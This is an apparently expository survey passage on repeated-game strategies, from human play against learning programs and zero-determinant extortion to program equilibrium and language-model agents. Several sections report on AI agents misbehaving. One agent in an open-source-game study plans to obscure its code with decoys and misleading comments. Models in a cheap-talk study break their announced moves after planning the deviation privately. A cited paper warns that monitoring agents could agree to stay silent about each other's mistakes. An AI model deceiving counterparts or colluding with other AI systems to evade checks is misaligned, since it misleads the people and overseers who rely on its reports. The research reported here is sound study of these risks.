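| **Fictitious play** | Best reply to all the person's past outputs | +224 |
| **Trial and error** | Keeps moving in the same direction while profit rises, otherwise reverses | +89 |
| **Reinforcement** | Favours outputs near those that have earned the most | 0 |
| **Imitation** | Copies whichever firm earned more in the last round | −557 |

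People earned more than the program against every rule except imitation, so Dürsch and colleagues conclude that people exploited the other four. The evidence is weaker when people's earnings are compared with the Nash profit of 1,296. First-time players averaged slightly less than that against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs, and less still against the reinforcement program. Many of them produced so much that they hurt the program without gaining anything themselves. People who played again earned more than the Nash profit on average against best response and fictitious play.

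The simplest way to exploit the best-response program was to act like Bully. One person produced 55 units in all 40 rounds, and the program soon settled near 27. Against this program, 19 per cent of people produced at least 50 units in 36 or more rounds in first games, and 32 per cent did in repeat games.

Another person found a cycle of four outputs that does better than any constant output. The program subtracts the person's previous output from 108 and replies with half the result, so its average output is easy to calculate.

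| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person floods the market for one round at a small loss, which drives the program out, and then takes large profits while the program gradually returns. The person averages 1,520 a round, close to the 1,522 of the best possible cycle. The program averages about 421, far below the 729 it would earn as an ordinary follower. The person who found this cycle commented "tried to trick him" and, after another game, "tricked him".

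Fictitious play responds to the whole history of play, so influencing it took more patience, and people's profits against it rose slowly. Its long memory would also let a person profit by changing strategy, much as in the three-column game. After a person has produced 54 for 30 rounds, the program produces about 27. If the person then cuts output to 41, they earn 1,640 in the next round and still earn about 1,580 in the tenth, because their average output, which the program responds to, has hardly changed.

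Nine of the ten highest-scoring players faced the reinforcement program. The best of them averaged 2,117 a round after the program got stuck at an output of around 10, which Dürsch and colleagues put down to luck.

They also simulated a player who forecast the program's next output perfectly, including its random variation, and best-responded to it without considering the effect on later rounds. In repeat games, people earned more than this player against the best-response, reinforcement and trial-and-error programs. The perfect forecaster earned less against the best-response program because two firms that each best-respond end up near the Nash equilibrium. Producing 54 is a poor reply to the program's current output, but it makes the program cut back. People earned less than the perfect forecaster against fictitious play, and much less against imitation.

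The imitation program was just as predictable, but nobody could lead it by producing more. Both firms sell at the same price, so while the price is above cost, the one that produces more earns more. If a person produces 54 units to take the lead, the program copies them and both earn nothing. Even the best first-time players earned less than the Nash profit against it. The program earned slightly more than its opponents, but both sides' profits fell as the game went on. Fictitious play, which people did exploit, was the most successful of the five programs and settled at a profit of more than 1,000 a round.

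People played less aggressively when their pay depended on their profits. According to Duersch and colleagues' companion paper, they produced an average of 43 units, compared with about 48 or 49 among those who received a fixed payment or none. People also produced much less in a similar experiment with human opponents, so the results against programs may overstate how aggressively people would play against each other.

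## Fixed rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, from tit-for-tat to extortion

The programs in Dürsch and colleagues' market learned as they played, so their behaviour kept shifting. Tit-for-tat also reacts to its opponent, but its rule never changes, so anyone who understands the rule can predict its response to each move. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes the two computer tournaments that made it famous. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, and each pair played five matches of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat was the shortest entry, at four lines of code, and it won with an average of 2.52 points a round, compared with 2.10 for the field. It won the second tournament against 62 entries from people who had seen the first results. Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected, but it won both tournaments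 by getting other programs to cooperate.

Axelrod attributes part of tit-for-tat's success to its clarity. It answers each defection with one defection, so the other player soon sees the pattern and realizes that cooperating is the best reply. A player in the prisoner's dilemma benefits from being understood because they need the other side's cooperation, whereas a chess player benefits from hiding their intentions because they gain from any mistake the opponent makes.

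The cleverer entries failed in several ways. Some combined chance with rules so complicated that their moves looked random, and an opponent has no reason to cooperate with a player that doesn't seem to react. Others calculated a best response without considering how their own moves would change the opponent's, so they often got stuck in mutual defection. "Permanent retaliation", which never cooperates again after a single defection, is easy to understand, but it kept defecting against opponents that would have returned to cooperation.

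### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one mistakes the other's cooperation for a defection. The mistaken player defects in the next round, the other copies it, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each alternately earns 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they earned by cooperating. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it may leave them both defecting instead.

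If mistakes keep happening, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. They average 2.25 points per round each, the same as two players choosing their moves by coin toss. Rarer mistakes only delay this. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, credit Per Molander with showing in 1985 that tit-for-tat breaks down under arbitrarily small error rates.

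Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread any move. At that rate, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.46 points per round over 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat still came first, because many of its rivals were less forgiving and recovered from errors even less often. Axelrod nevertheless advises responding with slightly less than the provocation.

*Generous tit-for-tat* lets some defections pass so that a mistake doesn't cause endless retaliation. If it forgives one in four, a mistake leads to three retaliations on average. But an opponent can exploit too much forgiveness. If the rule forgives a share g of defections, an opponent that defects every second round earns 5 when it defects and 3g on average when it cooperates. Its average payoff per round, (5 + 3g)/2, is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation once g is above one third.

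### How an extortioner ties two payoffs together

Tit-for-tat gives both players the same average payoff in a long match. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a rule with an equally short memory can fix an unequal division instead. Call a player's *surplus* its average payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. An extortioner chooses a number χ above 1 and enforces

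extortioner's surplus = χ × opponent's surplus

whatever the opponent does. Its rule consists of four probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3 uses 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
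|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The last column is 26 times the change in every row, so it also averages zero. This means that the extortioner's average surplus is three times the opponent's, however the opponent plays.

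Other values of χ work the same way, with 26 replaced by any number large enough to keep the four probabilities between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1. Press and Dyson derived the relation by making a determinant equal zero, so they call rules of this kind *zero-determinant strategies*.

The opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by cooperating in every round. Let x be the extortioner's payoff and y the opponent's. In any round, 3x + 2y is 15 if the opponent cooperates and less if it defects, so the average payoffs also satisfy 3x + 2y ≤ 15. The extortioner enforces x = 3y − 2 on the averages, so 11y − 6 ≤ 15, and y is at most 21/11, or about 1.91. At that maximum, the extortioner gets 41/11, or about 3.73, and cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds.

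Whether this is exploitation depends on the baseline. The opponent can guarantee itself 1 a round (its security level), and it gets 0.91 more than that against the extortioner, which is why a payoff-maximising opponent cooperates. Compared with mutual cooperation, the baseline for this section, the opponent loses 1.09 a round and the extortioner gains 0.73.

| χ | Extortioner's payoff if the opponent always cooperates | Opponent's payoff |
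|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| No limit | approaches 4.33 | approaches 1 |

A greedier extortioner leaves its opponent less reason to cooperate. At the limit the opponent has no reason to, because cooperating earns it only 1 a round, the same as defecting. The leader in Collina and colleagues' 300-round schedule came close to that limit, earning about 4.3 a round while its follower earned barely more than 1.

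### Giving in or holding out

Press and Dyson simulated a player who faced an extortioner with χ = 5 and kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its own payoff. In every run the player ended up cooperating fully, though they did not prove that this always happens. They did prove that neither a longer memory nor rapid changes of strategy would let the opponent escape the relation the extortioner enforces between the two players' payoffs.

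An opponent can still refuse to cooperate. Against χ = 3, constant defection lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might offer better terms later. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing.

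The advantage can shift to the extortioner's opponent if the opponent also sticks to a fixed rule. In an endless match, tit-for-tat enforces equal surpluses, while the extortioner enforces a ratio of three to one. Both can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so the two players end up defecting and earn 1 each. An extortioner able to learn would then do better by giving up extortion. As in chicken, the advantage goes to whichever player the other believes will not adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues similarly that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

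Two extortioners also earn only 1 each, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. More cooperative strategies can therefore take over a population of extortioners. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) concludes from earlier theory that extortioners succeed only if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents change theirs.

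### Generous rules, and a rule that removes the incentive

A *generous* zero-determinant rule uses the payoff for mutual cooperation, 3, as its reference point instead of the payoff for mutual defection. It makes the generous player's shortfall below 3 a fixed multiple of the opponent's. If the multiple is three and the opponent averages 2.8, the generous player averages 2.4. The opponent's best response is again to cooperate in every round, but now both players get 3.

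A generous player risks a loss that an extortioner avoids. Against an opponent that always defects, the generous rule in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperates in 4 out of 13 rounds. The opponent averages 2.23 and the generous player 0.69, which is below its security level of 1. An extortioner never averages less than 1 in a long match. The generous player therefore relies on its opponent to find the best response.

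Press and Dyson found that a player can even set the opponent's payoff at any level from 1 to 3. For example, cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the same order as in the table, gives the opponent exactly 2 a round on average. The opponent's choices affect only the first player's payoff. A learner that cares only about its own reward therefore can't increase it by adapting to a player who uses such a rule, however steady that player is. If both players use rules of this kind, they can agree to set each other's payoff at 3, and neither can gain by defecting.

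### People against extortionate and generous programs

Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing that the opponent was a program or how long the match would last. Each point was worth 10 cents. Two of the programs were strong, with a ratio of three to one, and two were mild, with a ratio of three to two.

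| Program | Both cooperated | Only the program cooperated | Only the person cooperated | Both defected | Program's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | 69% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 1.92 |
| **Mild extortion** | 86% | 0% | 79% | 0% | 2.08 |
| **Mild generosity** | 100% | 8% | 100% | 15% | 2.35 |
| **Strong generosity** | 100% | 18% | 100% | 36% | 2.37 |

The middle columns give the program's chance of cooperating after each outcome. As the theory predicts, the extortioners earned more than their human opponents, and the generous programs earned less than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortioners. Judging from their payouts, people earned about 1.28 points a round against strong extortion and 2.80 against strong generosity.

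People cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with extortioners and 67.7 per cent with generous programs. A third of those playing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one person out of 30 playing generous programs. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as costly punishment. A person who cooperated 10 per cent less with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants wrote afterwards that a wish for equality had influenced them.

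The cost figures can't show that people intended to punish, because under the strong extortioner's rule each cent a person gives up costs the program about three. People may also have found the extortioners harder to understand. Hilbe and colleagues argue that the two kinds of program were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. But a generous program always cooperated after the person cooperated. After mutual defection, a person who tried cooperating with the strong extortioner got nothing in that round and then had only a 54 per cent chance of a cooperative reply. Many participants seem to have copied their opponent, cooperating in 81.1 per cent of rounds after it cooperated and 22.0 per cent after it defected. Two players who copy each other's defections can get stuck in mutual defection even if neither wants to punish.

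Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students in China and the two strong programs. They varied the length of the match (60 or 500 rounds) and whether people knew they were playing a computer program, with 32 people in each of the eight conditions. Extortion earned more than generosity only when people knew and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 against 2.26. When people knew but played 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When people did not know, generosity earned more, and by a larger margin in the longer matches.

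In the long matches with a known program, people's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 3.13 points per round over the last 60 rounds, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The generous program earned about as much as it had in the German study, so most of the difference between the studies comes from people giving in to extortion.

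Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to learn a rule that involves chance. Another possible explanation, based on Press and Dyson's account, is that someone who knows the opponent is a program has little hope that refusing will change its terms. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that time alone is not enough, because people's cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500-round matches when they didn't know it was a program.

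Some people also try extortion when they play each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that they succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games their attempts only destroy cooperation. Unequal power also helps extortioners, because a partner who can be replaced has less to gain from holding out. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports on groups in which one player held a stronger position and could have a partner replaced. Of the 29 stronger players, 13 became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for the other 16, and their partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

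### What one round of memory can enforce

Press and Dyson studied endless matches and rules that depend only on the previous round. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) asked which relations between the average payoffs a player could enforce in matches that may end after any round, using a rule of any complexity. They allowed nonlinear relations and games with more than two actions. They proved that a longer memory does not let a player enforce more relations. If any rule can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only the opponent's last action and the probabilities with which the player chose its own last action.

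In some games, an even simpler rule is enough for extortion. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. An extortioner returns three out of every four favours and never cooperates otherwise. An opponent who always cooperates then receives 1.5 points a round on average and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.5, while the extortioner receives 2 and loses 0.75, for a net gain of 1.25. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 1. The extortioner's gain stays 2.5 times the opponent's however often the opponent cooperates. The rule is only slightly less generous than tit-for-tat, and an opponent might easily take the missing favours for mistakes.

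The chance that a match will end limits what a player can enforce. Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the smallest chance of continuing at which a player can enforce each relation between the two players' payoffs, and an efficient way to compute it. They also prove that no rule can guarantee equal payoffs in a match that may end. For example, an opponent of tit-for-tat can defect from the first round onward and finish 5 points ahead. That lead averages only 0.0005 points a round over 10,000 rounds, but one point a round over five.

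### Noise, and players who infer each other's intentions

Instead of forgiving a fixed share of defections, a player can try to work out which ones were accidents. Mahadew and Shock built an agent that does this in matches where chance reverses some intended moves. The agent is given the error rate, estimates what the opponent meant to do, and learns how the opponent's intentions respond to each outcome. It picks its moves partly for their payoff and partly for what they will reveal about the opponent. A second agent learns in the same way but treats every move as intended.

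The table gives average payoffs per round in their preliminary runs of 1,000 rounds.

| Share of moves reversed | Intention-inferring agent against tit-for-tat | Two intention-inferring agents | Two agents that take moves at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.96 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 5% | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.66 |
| 10% | 2.57 | 2.76 | 2.61 |
| 15% | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| 20% | 2.28 | 1.89 | 2.28 |

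Against tit-for-tat, the payoff falls gradually as errors become more common. With 10 per cent of moves reversed, both sides cooperated in about 70 per cent of rounds, close to the 74 per cent for an agent that always meant to cooperate. Two intention-inferring agents playing each other did better than the pair with tit-for-tat at low error rates, but their cooperation fell sharply as errors increased. In the main experiment, with 5,000 rounds, they cooperated in only a quarter of rounds once the error rate reached 15 per cent.

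Cooperation collapsed because the agents lost confidence in each other's future intentions, not because they mistook accidents for hostility. Mahadew and Shock calculate that even at an error rate of 15 per cent, an agent could still tell the two apart almost perfectly over five rounds. But its estimate of the chance that the other agent would go on meaning to cooperate fell from 0.907 a round (0.61 over five rounds) at a 10 per cent error rate to 0.761 a round (0.26 over five) at 15 per cent. Each agent then had good reason to expect real defections and retaliated, and the other correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate. Tit-for-tat cannot start this spiral, because its rule stays the same whatever the other agent believes about it.

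Such an agent can sometimes exploit a fixed rule. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. Both of Mahadew and Shock's agents learned to defect against it continually once there was any noise. The rule then alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0 and the agent 5, and defecting, which earns each of them 1. The agent averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, while the rule averages 0.5, half its security level.

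Only the first agent knows the error rate, so the comparison between the two is not quite even. The two agents also differed little against tit-for-tat in the preliminary runs. How often an agent revised its estimates mattered more when two intention-inferring agents met. At a 10 per cent error rate, pairs that updated every five rounds averaged 1.93, and pairs that updated every 50 rounds averaged 2.76.

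## Agents that show their program or announce their move

Mahadew and Shock's agents had to infer each other's intentions from their moves. A player can disclose its strategy before the first move so that its opponent doesn't have to infer it. In the prisoner's dilemma, disclosing a plan to cooperate whatever happens would invite defection, but a computer program can follow a rule that depends on what its opponent has disclosed.

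### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that chooses the player's action. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file, so one program can read another. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would rather keep their own space closed. Each can submit this program:

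*If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The table shows the payoffs in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Matching program | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching program** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

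Two players who submit the matching program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. The matching program responds to the opponent's code within the same round, whereas tit-for-tat can punish a defection only in later rounds. A player who uses the matching program never gets less than the security level of 1, because the program cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates.

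Disclosure makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

The result can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any pair of average payoffs that two players could get from some choice of strategies, as long as each gets at least their security level. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates 40 per cent of the time for player 1 and always for player 2, but defects if the other player's program is different. Player 1 then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, and player 2 averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Player 2 would get 3 from mutual cooperation, but has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn at most 1.

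Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two programs with the same rule defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space would also make them defect, and each player would earn 1 instead of 3. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), at least four works since 1984 have described this program, but two players who copied it from different works would probably defect against each other.

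Some more robust programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Others usually simulate the opponent and copy its choice, as in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play games in which players see each other's code. Disclosed code is useful only to a player who understands it, so they first gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when random text replaced the names in the code.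 Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

In the main experiment, two agents wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In every stage, both agents wrote a new program, and the programs played each other for ten rounds. Before writing, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. During play, each program could also read the opponent's current code. All the agents used the same model, Kimi-K2, with one of three instructions:

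- The payoff-maximising agent had to get the highest score it could.
- The cooperative agent had the same aim but was to cooperate wherever possible, avoid deceiving or harming its opponent, and defend itself if necessary.
- The deceptive agent could mislead its opponent whenever that helped its score.

The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players, each assigned a colour, move around a small grid collecting coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

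All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones, relative to what two cooperative agents earn together. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the amount moderate but give no number in their text. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, despite their instructions.

In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its payoff-maximising opponent's code contained no randomness, so the opponent's next move was easy to calculate. The agent wrote a program that tried each of its own possible moves against the predicted reply and chose the best. It also planned to hide the calculation with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished code contains neither, and a careful reader can see what it does. The plan still shows that an agent can disclose its real code and try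 to make it hard to understand.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler with each stage as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Most later programs responded to the opponent's moves and made little use of its code. The agents still took the opponent's previous program into account when they wrote a new one. GPT-4o, which classified the programs in both games, found such a connection in all but 9.9 per cent of cases after the first stage. In the Coin Game, by contrast, the programs mostly grew more complex.

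Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. Payoff-maximising agents took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Pairs of programs written independently cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over ten matches. That suggests a way around the fragility of exact matching, but the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback. Two tit-for-tat programs would cooperate in every round without reading each other's code.

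The main experiment covered only two-player games and assumed that each player could see all of the other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that the models' training data may have included writing about these strategies, so the agents may not have discovered tit-for-tat on their own. They cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's strategies failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

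### Announcements that do not bind

In these games, an agent plays the code it discloses, but it may not make the move it announces. Economists call an announcement *cheap talk* if making it doesn't itself change the payoffs and the speaker is free to do something else. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a player who intends to defect benefits from promising to cooperate, because defecting earns 5 if the opponent believes the promise and cooperates. The promise therefore gives the opponent no reason to cooperate. In chicken, an announcement can work without being binding, because if one driver says they will go straight and the other believes it and yields, going straight is the first driver's best move.

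Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied such announcements among language-model agents. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it intended to do and what it would say. The agents then announced their moves one after another, and each could see the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent chose its actual move in private. After each round, the agents saw everyone's moves and payoffs and rated how much they trusted each other.

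The experiments used three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) and six games. The last three columns show how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

| Game | Rules for five players | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | Order a cheap dish (worth 5, costs 2) or an expensive one (worth 10, costs 8), then split the bill equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
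| **El Farol bar** | Stay home for 0, or go and get 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Tragedy of the commons** | Catch up to 5 fish each; everyone gets 0 if the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | Volunteer for 0, or refuse and get 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| **Public goods** | Put up to 5 tokens in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally | 26% | 20% | 88% |
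| **Weakest link** | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; earn three times the group's lowest effort minus twice your own | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest across the games. Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans already included the deviation in over 90 per cent of cases.

A broken announcement does not always hurt anyone. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents playing together announced the expensive dish and then almost always ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99, close to the 3 that each agent gets if everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and got 2 each. An agent that reliably does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as an honest one once others notice the pattern. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion paper on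 single-round games, classifies broken promises by whether they help or hurt the agent and the group.

### Unequal payoffs in mixed groups

Groups that combined two models often had unequal payoffs. The table gives average payoffs per round in the diner's dilemma. When one agent used a different model from the rest, it announced first.

| Group | Each agent in the minority | Each agent in the majority |
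|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Two Llama, three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 |

An agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by always ordering the expensive dish. A lone Llama agent earned well below this security level, which is the strictest baseline for exploitation. Its average payoffs match what it would earn if the others always ordered the expensive dish and it ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT agents and 52 per cent with Claude agents. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Hearing the other announcements first did not help. A lone Llama agent that announced last earned only 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

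Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. The payoffs of the lone Llama agents fit this explanation, but other results do not. Llama agents playing together ordered the cheap dish even though they had all announced the expensive one. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned far more than the GPT agents.

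The researchers also measured how often agents' moves matched the other model's announcements. With one Llama agent among four Claude agents, Claude's moves matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time, while Llama's matched Claude's 55 per cent of the time. A match may be a coincidence, since an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match anyone who announces that dish. The payoff differences are therefore better established than their cause.

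Unequal payoffs do not always mean exploitation. In the El Farol game, a lone Claude agent that announced first averaged a payoff of 7.40 among four Llama agents, who got almost nothing. But Llama agents also got almost nothing when they played only with each other. They nearly always stayed at home, which left an opportunity unused that Claude then took. Shi and colleagues describe the differences in this game as minimal in their main text, although their appendix lists several large ones.

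Shi and colleagues caution that their results come from three models, six games and ten rounds, and that the rates should not be used as estimates for deployed systems. The private plans are also text that the models generated, and may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. Asking for the intended move and the announcement separately may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether the payoff gaps persist when agents are told explicitly what an announcement means.

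### When disclosure is safe

In the prisoner's dilemma and games like it, disclosing a plan to cooperate is safe only if the plan is conditional and the other side can verify it. Honesty alone is not enough. In some mixed groups, GPT and Claude agents learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose to about 4 out of 5. They still earned only 2 each, because they ordered that dish whatever the others did, so nobody had a reason to order a cheaper one. In other games, an unconditional plan can be safe to disclose, such as always hunting stag in the stag hunt or choosing heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies.

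Contracts meet both conditions without software, because each party is bound only if the other signs, and a court can enforce the terms. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives another example, a shop's promise to match any competitor's lower price. If two shops make this promise, neither can win customers by undercutting the other, so both can charge the monopoly price. The shops benefit from being predictable, but their customers pay more.

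Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents assigned to check each other's work. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. Agents that are supposed to report each other's mistakes could cooperate by making a reliable agreement to stay silent.

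## Language-model and sequence-model agents that adapt to each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents wrote a new program at every stage, but the language model behind them stayed the same. If a developer instead keeps training a model on the games it plays, each game changes how the model plays later ones. Another agent can then choose its moves to influence what the model learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. The optimiser facing a no-regret learner could work out such a plan in advance from the learner's rule, whereas the shapers in this section are themselves learning programs.

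The baseline for exploitation here is what the opponent would earn against another ordinary learner.

### Looking one step ahead

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its strategy, in small steps. An ordinary or *naive* learner takes whichever step would raise its own payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, which assumes that the opponent is about to take such a step. The LOLA agent maximises its payoff after that step:

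V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' payoffs, θ₁ and θ₂ are their parameters, and η is the size of the opponent's step. Because the opponent's step depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can steer that step in its own favor by changing its strategy.

The favour-trading version of the prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the opponent cooperates in a share y of rounds and the ego agent returns a share p of those favours. The opponent earns (2p − 1)y a round, so it learns to cooperate more if p is above one half. The ego agent earns (2 − p)y. A naive ego agent lowers p, because returning fewer favours saves it points. A LOLA agent changes p in proportion to

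−y + 2η(2 − p)

The first term is the immediate loss from returning more favours, and the second is the gain from the opponent's next step. With y = 0.2, p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the sum is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the LOLA agent raises p.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

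| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive and naive** | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| **LOLA and naive** | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA and LOLA** | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. A naive learner scored lower than its LOLA opponent but 0.45 higher than it would have against another naive learner, so LOLA did not exploit it by this section's baseline. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA, but this did not improve its score, which was −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent.

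LOLA needs to know the opponent's parameters or estimate them from its moves. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60 per cent when they estimated them. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

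Later methods don't require access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule. The shaper keeps playing while its opponent updates several times, and training rewards the shaper for its total payoff across all of those updates. The shaper can therefore learn from experience how its moves change the opponent.

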